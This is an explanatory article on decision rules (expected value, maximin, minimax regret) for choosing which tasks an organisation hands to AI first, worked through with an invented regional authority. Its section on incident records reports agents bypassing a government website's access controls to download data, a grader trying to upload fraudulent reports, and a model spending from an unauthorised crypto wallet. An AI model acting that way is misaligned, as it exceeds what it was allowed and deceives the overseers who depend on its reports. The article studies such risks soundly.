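# Choosing which tasks to hand to AI first: expected value, minimax regret and robustness

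## The planner's problem and why the risks are poorly measured

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result of a choice depends on facts the chooser does not know. Economists, statisticians and engineers mostly apply it to investments, medical treatments and public policies. It also fits a problem that many organisations now have, which is deciding which tasks to hand to AI systems first when nobody knows quite how often the systems will fail. Delegation here means letting an AI system do a task whose result the planner will act on, whether or not anyone checks it.

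A planner could use several rules to decide which tasks to hand to AI first. One is to rank tasks by expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. A third is robustness, which means choosing an option that stays good enough even if the estimates are badly off. These rules can disagree. The disagreement matters most when the probabilities are unreliable, and the probabilities of AI failure are very unreliable.

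### Acts, states and payoffs

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out the standard parts of a decision problem. A decision maker has a set of available acts and a list of states of nature, which are the ways the world may turn out to be. A welfare function w(c, s) gives the payoff of act c if s is the true state. A planner who knew the true state would pick the act with the highest payoff in that state.

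A hypothetical regional authority could delegate four tasks to AI: summarising permit applications (Task A), forecasting floods (Task B), drafting a long-range capacity plan (Task C), and live grid switching (Task D), which means opening and closing circuits on the power network as conditions change. In the three possible states, the AI is reliable, makes visible errors (which staff notice soon after they happen), or makes hidden errors (which are found only after people have built on them). Payoffs are in millions a year relative to keeping the task with people, before any spending on checks.

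| Invented example | AI reliable | Visible errors | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: permit summaries | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| B: flood forecasts | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| C: long-range capacity plan | 12 | 2 | −10 |
| D: live grid switching | 20 | −8 | −40 |
| Delegate nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The visible-errors column shows why the task matters as much as the AI. A mistake in a permit summary takes a few minutes to fix once someone spots it, but a wrong switching order may have cut power to a district by the time anyone notices. The table also simplifies by applying each column to all four tasks at once, though a real system could be reliable at summaries and very bad at switching.

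Some choices can be made without probabilities. An act is weakly dominated if another act does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one. Suppose a vendor offers the authority an older flood-forecasting system with payoffs of 6, 3 and −5. Task B with the newer system gives 7, 3 and −4, so the authority can reject the older system whatever anyone believes about AI. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that a chooser should drop dominated acts, at least when finding them requires no resources.

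Dominance eliminates none of the five rows in the table. Grid switching is best if the AI is reliable, flood forecasts are best if its errors are visible, and delegating nothing is best if they are hidden. Permit summaries and the capacity plan are not best in any column, but compared with any single rival, each does better in at least one column. It is normal for no option to be best in every column. The statistician Thomas Ferguson, whom Dominitz and Manski quote, called cases where one rule is best in every state "rare and uninteresting".

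"What should we delegate first?" can also mean three different things:

- Which single task should go first? The acts are then the five rows, and the planner picks one.
- Which set of tasks should go now? Each act is then a combination, and four tasks make sixteen combinations, counting the empty one.
- In what order should the rest follow? All four tasks can go over in 24 different orders, and timing starts to matter, because a year of running permit summaries might teach the authority something about the next task.

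Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer another. Under some rules, the best single task to hand over may not belong in the best pair, because its losses fall in the same state as the other task's.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

If the authority knew the probabilities of the three columns, it would face what the economist Frank Knight in 1921 called risk, as a roulette player does. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities of the states or the model linking acts to outcomes. Dominitz and Manski use the term more narrowly, as a synonym for ambiguity and Knightian uncertainty, where the chooser can list the states but puts no probability distribution on them. The wider definition suits a public body better because it covers disagreement. The authority's engineers and its AI vendor, for example, may each hold firm but very different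 probabilities for hidden errors.

Many cases fall in between. A planner may be confident that the chance of hidden errors lies between 1% and 20% but have no grounds for a narrower range. The problem is worse when the true state is missing from the planner's list. Decision theory offers little help there, because it starts from a list of states that the chooser has already written.

### Incidents without a count of uses

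The natural way to estimate probabilities is from past records. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, but public records of AI failure provide only a poor count of failures and no count of uses.

OpenAI, for example, had published 19 cases of misalignment by October 16, 2026. In these cases, a model ignores instructions or does things its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the 19 happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one June case, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader scoring the agent's work did not consistently flag the behaviour. In the most recent case, from October 6, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent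 reports on its findings.

These stories are alarming, but the authority cannot judge the risk from a count of 19 cases without knowing how many agent runs produced them. Nineteen in a thousand runs would be a disaster, while nineteen in a billion would be a superb record. The count also depends on how hard the company looks and what it chooses to report. According to a company note that Forlini quotes, OpenAI has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which could turn up more cases even if the agents were behaving better. In a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI conceded that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The scheme it then set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is voluntary.

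Larger collections have the same gap. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 487 records of agent-related events disclosed from 2022 through 2026. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those, or 24%, involved real harm to someone. Kumar and colleagues say the 24% mostly reflects how the events came to light rather than how dangerous the systems are. Across the whole registry, only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations involved real harm, compared with 179 of the 202 attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. The 24% rises to 40% when they leave out the ten websites that supplied the most records.

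Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 8% of the records for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems, a comparison that will interest anyone thinking about grid switching. The gap may well be real, but their data cannot establish it, because the two groups entered the registry by different routes and the researchers have neither counts of deployments nor matched systems to compare.

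Even the numerator, the number of incidents, is uncertain. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which covers only agents that knowingly acted against a user's intentions, lists 44. The two best-known general databases define an incident differently, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how one of them, run by the OECD, can split a single event into several entries when news coverage continues beyond a four-day window. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also notes that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that harms which build up slowly rarely produce an event anyone can report. This bias is especially serious for the authority because its hidden-errors column consists of such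 harms, for example an unnoticed mistake in a capacity plan's demand assumptions.

Some evidence is reassuring. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage and finds usage rising substantially faster, which would mean fewer failures per use. That finding held up under extensive sensitivity testing. Still, the incident index mixes realised harms, thwarted misuse and lawsuits, the usage index relies mostly on consumer figures, and businesses have reputational reasons to keep their failures quiet. A planner can take the finding as a hint that failures per use are falling, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for any task.

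### Moving models, rare disasters and unlike tests

Even a complete record would go out of date, and a planner who waits for a long record on one model is likely to find that the model has been replaced. On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September, and the case became public in October. By then, Forlini notes, GPT-6 Astra had replaced that family as the company's flagship.

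Rare failures take longer to measure. If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, a failure probability p of up to roughly 3/n is compatible with the record at the usual 95% level, because the chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to about 5% when p is 3/n. Three hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. The authority might collect that many permit summaries in a few years, but it will never collect that many capacity plans if it writes one every five years.

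Testing in advance helps to the extent that the tests resemble the job. Kumar and colleagues compared one well-known test suite, InjecAgent, with their registry. Its 1,054 cases cover three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces and all involve an attacker, while the registry holds 92 failures that involve none. An authority that tested its switching agent only against hackers would learn little about how the agent fails when no one is attacking it. Sheahan (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, makes the broader point in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however much testing came before.

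### What 272 experts believed

When records are sparse, planners often ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, but experts rated only those within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, in the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

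The panel's average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was highest, at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%). It fell to 12% when the panel assumed pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

That interval describes how precisely the survey estimates the panel's average. Individual experts disagreed much more than its width suggests. Their typical judgements clustered around "substantial" harm, the middle level, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also concede that people who volunteer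 for surveys on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and that subject experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for far larger disasters; one tournament's threshold was 800 million deaths. However, Saeri and colleagues found that their averages were within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, though a gap of that size is still large if a decision depends on whether a probability is 2% or 20%.

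The Delphi study is useful for showing what worries specialists, but it cannot fill in the authority's columns. Its probabilities are for broad kinds of harm across the whole world, and the authority needs probabilities for particular tasks. The study's scale of losses does not fit the table either. If the table's figures are in dollars, its worst entry, a loss of 40 million on grid switching, falls in the study's middle level, which covers losses from $1 million to $100 million.

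### Why more logs may not help

Whether the authority can rely on its own careful logs instead of outside evidence depends on which kind of ignorance it faces, a distinction from econometrics. Ignorance that comes from small samples, as in the 3/n problem, shrinks as data accumulate. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that an identification problem remains however large the sample grows, and thinks such problems are often the bigger difficulty. Missing data are the classic example of an identification problem. If some people never answer a survey, sending it to ten times as many people at the same response rate leaves the same proportion of answers missing.

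Dominitz and Manski show how to calculate the uncertainty that missing outcomes create. Their examples are opinion polls and medical treatments, but the same algebra applies to delegation. Suppose the authority handled 10,000 pieces of work last year, gave 3,000 of them to an AI system and judged 98% of those acceptable. The AI's success rate across all 10,000 would be 29.4% if it would have failed at every one of the other 7,000, and 99.4% if it would have succeeded at all of them. In general, with a share q delegated and a success rate m among those, the overall rate lies somewhere from qm to qm + (1 − q). The width of that interval is 1 − q, the share of work not delegated, and does not depend on the number of log entries. The interval in their polling example is even wider. In May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but the response rate was below 1.4%, so true support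 could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

For grid switching alone, q is zero because the authority has never delegated any of it, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. The three thousand entries about permits do not narrow this interval, and more of them would not either.

To get further, the planner could assume that the AI would do as well on the work people kept as on the work it received, which gives 98% for everything. This is the boldest assumption available, and statisticians call it assuming that data are missing at random. It is hard to believe here because the planner observes AI performance only on work that someone thought safe to hand over, so the AI would probably do worse on the rest. Economists have the same problem with wages, which they observe only for people who found the pay good enough to take the job.

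Logs that record the length, urgency and subject of each item, as well as success, could help the planner compare like with like, but they may not make the assumption true. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that the assumption becomes more credible as researchers record more background variables. Manski answers that nothing guarantees this in general, and that adding a variable can even make the assumption false where it was true before. The authority's case supports Manski, because recording more features of a permit application would not make it resemble a switching order in a storm.

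Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. A middle course between assuming nothing and assuming everything is to limit how much the unseen cases may differ from the seen ones. Suppose the authority assumes that the AI's success rate on the 7,000 items would be no better than on the delegated ones, and at most 20 percentage points worse. The overall rate then lies between 84% and 98%, which is narrow enough to use. This range depends on the 20-point limit, which cannot be determined from the existing logs.

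The authority could address this by collecting a different kind of data. It could run the AI beside its control room for a year, with engineers still operating the switches, and compare the AI's orders with theirs. This would not test how the AI copes with the results of its own commands. Within a task that it already delegates in part, the authority could choose at random which items go to the AI, so that the missing-at-random assumption holds by design. Random spot checks do the same for hidden errors, which the log otherwise records as successes. For failures that appear only in operation, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends partnering with the organisations that run the systems to obtain their own audit data, and keeping records of near misses, as aviation has long done.

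The authority should not settle the choice by leaving a state out of the table. Dominitz and Manski warn against two mistakes in listing states. One is the nihilism of admitting every conceivable possibility and ignoring credible information. The other is listing fewer states than is realistic, which makes acts look dominated when they are not. The authority could make the second mistake unintentionally, by excluding hidden errors as too speculative because nobody has logged one. With only two states left, flood forecasts (7 and 3) would dominate both permit summaries (4 and 2) and delegating nothing. This would eliminate the two most cautious options before the authority applied any rule for weighing them.

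## Expected value: ranking tasks by probability-weighted payoff

To rank tasks by expected value, the planner needs a probability P(s) for each state s. The expected value of act c is then

EV(c) = Σ P(s) × w(c, s),

where w(c, s) is the payoff, as before, and the sum runs over all the states. The planner works this out for every act and picks the highest. If the authority gives the AI a 60% chance of being reliable, a 25% chance of making visible errors and a 15% chance of making hidden ones, the capacity plan is worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × (−10) = 6.2 million a year. The other tasks come to less, so the capacity plan goes first.

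Other probabilities change the order. In each row below, a different task comes first.

| Probability of reliable, visible errors, hidden errors | A: permit summaries | B: flood forecasts | C: capacity plan | D: grid switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 3.45 | 5.85 | 9.4 | **12.8** |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 2.75 | 4.35 | **6.2** | 4.0 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 1.8 | **2.3** | 1.9 | −7.8 |
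| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | **0.9** | 0.3 | −2.0 | −18.4 |

Delegating nothing has an expected value of zero whatever the probabilities. It ranks first only if hidden errors are likely enough to make the expected value of even permit summaries negative. For example, if hidden errors have an 80% chance and the other two states 10% each, permit summaries have an expected loss of 0.2 million a year and the other tasks lose more. Grid switching's expected value changes the most as the probabilities change, because its payoffs span 60 million, compared with 5 million for permit summaries.

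The capacity plan has an expected value of 6.2 million, but its actual payoff will be 12, 2 or −10 million. Boncompte Pons (2018), in *The expected value of perfect information in unrepeatable decision-making*, urges caution for this reason when people make a decision only once, since the average would show up only over thousands of repetitions. That worry seems natural for a plan the authority writes every five years, but the best-known argument for expected value does not rely on repetition.

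### Savage's argument

The statistician Leonard Savage gave that argument in 1954, in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He started from a person's preferences among acts, without assuming any probabilities, and set out conditions, or axioms, that he thought rational preferences should meet. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, and the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* both explain them in detail. Roughly, they are:

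- **P1, ordering.** The planner can compare any two acts, and the rankings never run in a circle.
- **P2, the sure-thing principle.** If two acts give the same result in some state, that shared result makes no difference to which one the planner prefers.
- **P3.** If one outcome is better than another, it is better in every state the planner considers possible.
- **P4.** Which of two events the planner would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
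- **P5.** The planner is not indifferent between all acts.
- **P6.** Adding a very bad outcome to an act does not reverse a strict preference if the probability of that outcome is small enough.

A seventh axiom covers acts with infinitely many outcomes, which the authority does not have.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks acts as if by expected value. Exactly one set of probabilities for the states, together with a utility scale for the outcomes, reproduces all the rankings. Only the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so doubling every payoff or adding three to all of them doesn't change the rankings. Utility doesn't have to equal money. If the authority thinks a loss of 40 million is more than 40 times as bad as a loss of 1 million, it should enter a number below −40.

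P6 can look wrong to someone who would not accept any chance of a regional blackout. *Decision Theory* discusses a similar axiom, using the example of people who say they would never risk death for $10 but would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

P2 is more controversial. In the authority's table, permit summaries and the capacity plan both have a payoff of 2 if errors are visible. Suppose the planner prefers the capacity plan, and then a new compensation rule lowers that payoff to −5 for both tasks. Many people would become more cautious and switch to permit summaries. P2 forbids the switch because the new rule lowers both tasks' payoffs by the same amount.

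To see why switching looks inconsistent, suppose the authority learns before choosing that errors will not be visible. With or without the compensation rule, it now has to choose between payoffs of 4 or −1 and payoffs of 12 or −10. A planner who sticks to the original preferences will choose differently with and without the rule because of a payoff that can no longer occur. A planner who chooses the same way in both cases has to abandon one of those preferences, and might even prefer not to receive the information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, build several cases like this against theories that allow people to prefer known odds to unknown ones. In these cases, people let sunk costs sway them, turn down free information or pick dominated acts.

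Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such behaviour reflects basic trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are ambiguous. That may be right, but a public authority would still struggle to explain to an auditor why it refused a free test.

Betting gives a simpler version of the charge. Suppose the authority would pay 60, 30 and 30 cents for three tickets, each of which pays $1 in a different one of the three states. Someone could sell it all three for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1, so the authority would lose 20 cents whichever state occurred. As Pawitan and Lee recount, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that betting prices avoid such sure losses only if they obey the laws of probability.

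Savage's argument also needs states whose probabilities do not depend on the planner's choice, and *Decision Theory* treats this as a serious limitation. The authority's table may not meet this requirement, because an AI's reliability can differ from task to task. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a version of expected value that avoids the problem by using probabilities conditional on each act. If the four rows of probabilities above belong to Tasks A, B, C and D respectively, flood forecasts rank first at 4.35, followed by permit summaries at 3.45, the capacity plan at 1.9 and grid switching at −18.4. A planner with separate evidence about each task should calculate expected value this way.

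### Coherent probabilities with no basis

Savage's theorem does not determine which probabilities the authority should use, so an authority could make up its numbers and still satisfy every axiom. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) notes that someone who gives zero probability to smoking being dangerous breaks none of the axioms, and that no evidence will change that person's mind.

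Their main example is a public health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational for the official to pick probabilities arbitrarily and act on them. They say the same of a government considering war over a suspected nuclear weapons programme when its experts disagree. If a 90% chance of a working weapon would justify war but a 20% chance would not, the government should not assume 90% just because it needs a number.

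They hold that rationality requires both coherent choices and beliefs that evidence can justify, and that sometimes nobody can have both. They describe two common responses. The official can fall back on a default or use a cautious rule such as maximin, which picks the act whose worst payoff is best. They admit that neither is perfectly rational, since a default favours the status quo and maximin violates P2.

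Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, reply that people can use a prior (probabilities chosen before new evidence arrives) even if it is rough. Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, sees no reason to recommend that policymakers deliberately violate the sure-thing principle. He also warns that people who never state their probabilities may follow procedures that imply beliefs they would firmly reject if they saw them written down.

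The authority can check whether its own beliefs justify delegating nothing. That choice has the highest expected value only if the probability of hidden errors exceeds the sum of four times the probability of reliable AI and twice the probability of visible errors. If reliable AI and visible errors are equally likely, the probability of hidden errors must be above 75%. An authority that delegates nothing out of general caution is acting as if it believed hidden errors were roughly that likely, and it may well not believe that.

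Another reply is to average over several priors. If four engineers each hold the prior in one of the four rows above and the authority trusts them equally, the averages are about 49% for reliable AI, 26% for visible errors and 25% for hidden ones. The capacity plan then comes first at about 3.9 million, ahead of flood forecasts at 3.2 million. This settles the choice, but equal weights are no easier to justify than a single prior. The average also hides the disagreement, because it would be the same if all four engineers had agreed on those numbers.

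Sensitivity testing, varying the doubtful numbers to see when the decision changes, is more informative. Suppose the authority holds the chance of visible errors at 25%, varies the chance of hidden errors and gives the remaining probability to reliable AI. Grid switching is best when the chance of hidden errors is below about 9%, the capacity plan from 9% to 32%, flood forecasts from 32% to 42%, and permit summaries from 42% to 70%. Above 70%, it is best to delegate nothing. A planner who is confident only that the chance is between 1% and 20% can rule out everything except grid switching and the capacity plan. The planner still has to find out whether the chance is above or below 9%, which is a much narrower question than how reliable the AI is.

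The test helps only if the planner varies the numbers that matter. Sims complains that studies of monetary policy under uncertainty varied the coefficients of their models but ignored larger unknowns, such as whether a central bank could lose control of a deflationary spiral. The authority would make a similar mistake if it varied the probabilities but not the −40 for switching. Switching ranks first under the first row's probabilities until that loss exceeds 108 million, but under the second row's only if the loss is below about 25 million.

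### When an imperfectly aligned AI is good enough

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models the AI as an agent with its own beliefs and goals, whereas this section has so far treated it as part of the background. The paper works out when a person, the principal, should let the agent decide. It considers three features of the agent: its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its value alignment (how closely its objectives match the principal's) and its reach (which problems and options it has access to).

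They begin with an agent that shares the principal's values and faces the same problems. In their terminology, the principal "values" the agent if handing over any decision problem whatsoever is at least as good in expectation as choosing alone. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that this holds exactly when the principal "totally trusts" the agent. Total trust means that if the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal expects it to be at least t too:

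E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t for every quantity X and threshold t,

where E_π is the principal's expectation and E is the agent's. In one of their examples, the principal thinks two states equally likely, while the agent gives the true state a probability of 80% or 90%, depending on which state it is. Each of two bets wins 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other. A principal choosing alone expects 0, but the agent always picks the winning bet, so delegating is worth 1.

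Handing over every problem becomes much harder to justify once values can differ. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is rational only if the principal would agree with the agent's ranking of acts after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that any two acts can be combined into another available act that follows one in some states and the other in the rest. If the agent would choose b in some circumstances where the principal would prefer a, one can construct a problem whose two options match a and b in those circumstances and are identical in all others. Handing over every problem includes handing over this one, which makes the principal worse off because the agent picks the option the principal likes less.

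Delegating a known kind of problem requires less agreement between the principal and the agent. Suppose the principal will have to accept or refuse a bet on rain, which costs x and pays 1 if it rains, and thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%. The principal thinks the agent is badly underconfident, and that rain is certain if the estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%. If the bet costs 0.9 and the agent's estimate is 60%, the principal would want to take the bet and the agent would refuse it. Even so, the principal expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing alone, whatever the bet costs, and strictly better if it costs between 0.4 and 0.6.

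Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's reach affect which problems come up. They treat each problem as a gamble to accept or refuse, and define a loss L as the average amount lost by accepting losing gambles or missed by refusing winning ones. If the principal and the agent would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the agent's L is no higher than the principal's. If they would face different gambles, Herrmann and colleagues subtract from each L the gains on the winning gambles accepted, and compare the net scores. Plain average payoffs are a safer guide in that case, because the net score counts a missed gain as a loss even though refusing a gamble has a payoff of zero.

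Their worked examples use two people called Alice and Bob:

- **Noisy values.** A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice would open it, for an average of 2. Bob learns one value that the box does not hold, but he values every outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. Over the twelve possible cases his choices would earn Alice an average of 1.92, so she should narrowly decline. The published scores of −2.0 for Alice and −0.917 for Bob (lower is better) exaggerate the gap, because Bob's total omits two of his successes.
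- **Different attitudes to money.** A box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice would leave it shut. Bob again gets a clue, judges amounts by their square roots and charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate, but their own list of cases gives her an average loss of about $2, even if Bob charges only when he opens the box. Without the fee she would gain about $23, so Bob's help is worth having at a lower price.
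- **Wider reach.** Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can get to three boxes and he can get to five, including the two best. Her average payoff is 0.67 and his is 1.9. The difference leaves room for some misalignment, such as a fee. Reach can also hurt, if it exposes the agent to much worse problems.

The model assumes both parties maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this rarely holds, particularly for neural networks, but expect opaque systems to make delegation harder to justify. For the authority, their results favour tasks with a narrow and familiar range of problems. Flood forecasting is fairly close to that, so better forecasts could make up for some misalignment. A system with standing control of the grid will meet situations that nobody listed in advance, so the authority would need much more confidence in the system's goals.

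A principal who ranks options by expected value can still delegate badly by underestimating the AI's misalignment. In a simple model from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), the principal can take a default action with an expected loss of σ², study the problem and choose correctly with a loss of c, or delegate. The expected loss from delegating is E[b²], the average squared gap between the AI's choice and the ideal one. A principal who perceives the gap as r times its true size expects a loss of only r²E[b²]. If σ² is 4 and E[b²] is 9, a principal who perceives the gap correctly never delegates, because the default has a smaller expected loss. A principal who perceives half the true gap expects a loss of 2.25 from delegating, and so delegates whenever c is greater than 2.25.

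### Expected regret and the value of perfect information

The loss L is an example of expected regret. Regret is the best payoff available in a state minus the payoff of the act chosen. In the authority's table the best payoffs are 20 if the AI is reliable, 3 if its errors are visible and 0 if they are hidden. The capacity plan pays 12, 2 and −10, so its regrets are 8, 1 and 10. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the results are:

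| | Regret if reliable | Regret if visible errors | Regret if hidden errors | Expected regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: permit summaries | 16 | 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 2.75 |
| B: flood forecasts | 13 | 0 | 4 | 8.4 | 4.35 |
| C: capacity plan | 8 | 1 | 10 | **6.55** | **6.2** |
| D: grid switching | 0 | 11 | 40 | 8.75 | 4.0 |
| Delegate nothing | 20 | 3 | 0 | 12.75 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 12.75 in every row. If M(s) is the best payoff available in state s, then

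expected regret of c = Σ P(s) × [M(s) − w(c, s)] = Σ P(s) × M(s) − EV(c).

The term Σ P(s) × M(s) does not depend on the act, so the act with the highest expected value has the lowest expected regret, whatever the probabilities. A planner who dislikes regret would therefore have to use something other than its average to reach a different choice.

The 12.75 million is also what the authority could expect if a perfect test revealed the true state before it chose, because it would then always pick the best act for that state. Without the test, the best it can expect is 6.2 million. The difference, 6.55 million, is the expected value of perfect information, and it equals the smallest expected regret. Boncompte Pons credits this equality to the philosopher Klemens Szaniawski, who published it in 1967.

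No real test is perfect, so this figure is an upper limit on a test's value. In an MIT lecture, Richard de Neufville recommends it as a quick way to exclude tests that cost more. For the other three sets of probabilities, the limits are 3.65, 5.75 and 4.0 million. The authority can therefore turn down a trial that costs 8 million for each year its findings would stay valid, without deciding which of the four sets is right.

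In a textbook example, a company owns land with a one in four chance of oil. Drilling earns $700,000 if there is oil and loses $100,000 if there is none, while selling the land earns $90,000. A company that drills a dry hole is $190,000 worse off than if it had sold, because it loses the sale as well as the $100,000. Perfect information would spare it that loss three times in four, so a company that is neutral about risk could reasonably pay up to three-quarters of $190,000, or $142,500. Boncompte Pons thinks the formula can produce absurdly high prices and argues that no company would pay this one when drilling would settle the question for $100,000, but that figure leaves out the lost sale. The authority could also find out whether the AI makes hidden errors by letting it run the grid, but if the AI does make them, that test would cost 40 million a year.

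## Minimax regret: the smallest worst shortfall

A planner who trusts no set of probabilities can still use maximin, which compares tasks by their worst payoffs. The statistician Abraham Wald thought this rule generally reasonable for people without probabilities to use. In the authority's table, the worst payoff is −1 million a year for permit summaries, −4 million for flood forecasts, −10 million for the capacity plan and −40 million for grid switching. Delegating nothing never pays less than zero, so maximin ranks it first and every task stays with people.

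### Why maximin rejects every task

Different payoffs would rarely change maximin's choice. Delegating nothing always earns zero, so maximin favors delegating a task only if it earns more than zero in every state, including the one where the AI makes hidden errors. If permit summaries earned $4 billion a year with reliable AI and lost $1 with hidden errors, maximin would still leave them with people. A good track record would not change this unless it ruled out hidden errors completely, and no finite number of clean runs can do that.

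Companies would have the same trouble with investments. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a headquarters that must decide how much a project manager may spend when it has no credible beliefs about how productive the project is. Because the project might produce nothing, a headquarters that maximised its worst-case profit would never invest, however good the project might turn out to be.

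The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only situations where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. Grid switching may meet the last condition, but permit summaries don't meet the last two, because the authority can survive a loss of 1 million and would welcome a gain of 4 million.

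Economists objected that maximin amounts to infinite risk aversion. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show in what sense this is true. If a payoff z has utility 1 − exp(−kz), a larger k means more risk aversion. As k grows without limit, the worst state dominates expected utility, however small its nonzero probability. A defender of maximin can answer that risk aversion presupposes probabilities, which the chooser lacks. That answer is weaker for an authority that knows something about the probabilities, for example that the chance of hidden errors is below 20%.

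Maximin can also lead to reckless choices. Suppose the authority enters its whole annual balance in the table instead of the difference each task makes. Suppose too that AI good enough for these jobs would shrink local employment and cost the authority 100 million a year in tax revenue, whatever it delegates. The reliable-AI column then becomes −96, −93, −88 and −80 for the four tasks and −100 for delegating nothing. Each of these is now the worst payoff in its row, so a loss that delegation cannot affect has reversed the maximin choice to grid switching, the riskiest task on the list.

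Anderson and Zachary describe a real version of this problem. The cost of Britain's future energy system depends heavily on whether homes switch to hydrogen heating, so a planner who chose electricity capacity by worst-case cost would also have to estimate the cost of hydrogen pipes. This is one reason planners prefer a rule that uses only the differences between options within each scenario.

### From payoffs to regrets

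Savage proposed such a rule in 1951, three years before he published his axioms for expected value. Instead of averaging an act's regrets over the states, minimax regret looks only at the largest. It picks the act c that minimises

max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)],

where d runs over all the available acts, including c. Planners also call the rule least worst regret.

For the authority, the first three columns below are the regrets from the previous section, and the last column is the largest regret in each row:

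| | AI reliable | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: permit summaries | 16 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| B: flood forecasts | 13 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| C: capacity plan | 8 | 1 | 10 | **10** |
| D: grid switching | 0 | 11 | 40 | 40 |
| Delegate nothing | 20 | 3 | 0 | 20 |

Under minimax regret, the capacity plan goes first. In any of the three states, the best alternative would have earned the authority at most 10 million a year more. Delegating nothing, the option selected under maximin, could leave it 20 million short of the best option. The 100 million tax loss would make no difference here, because it lowers every payoff in its column by the same amount.

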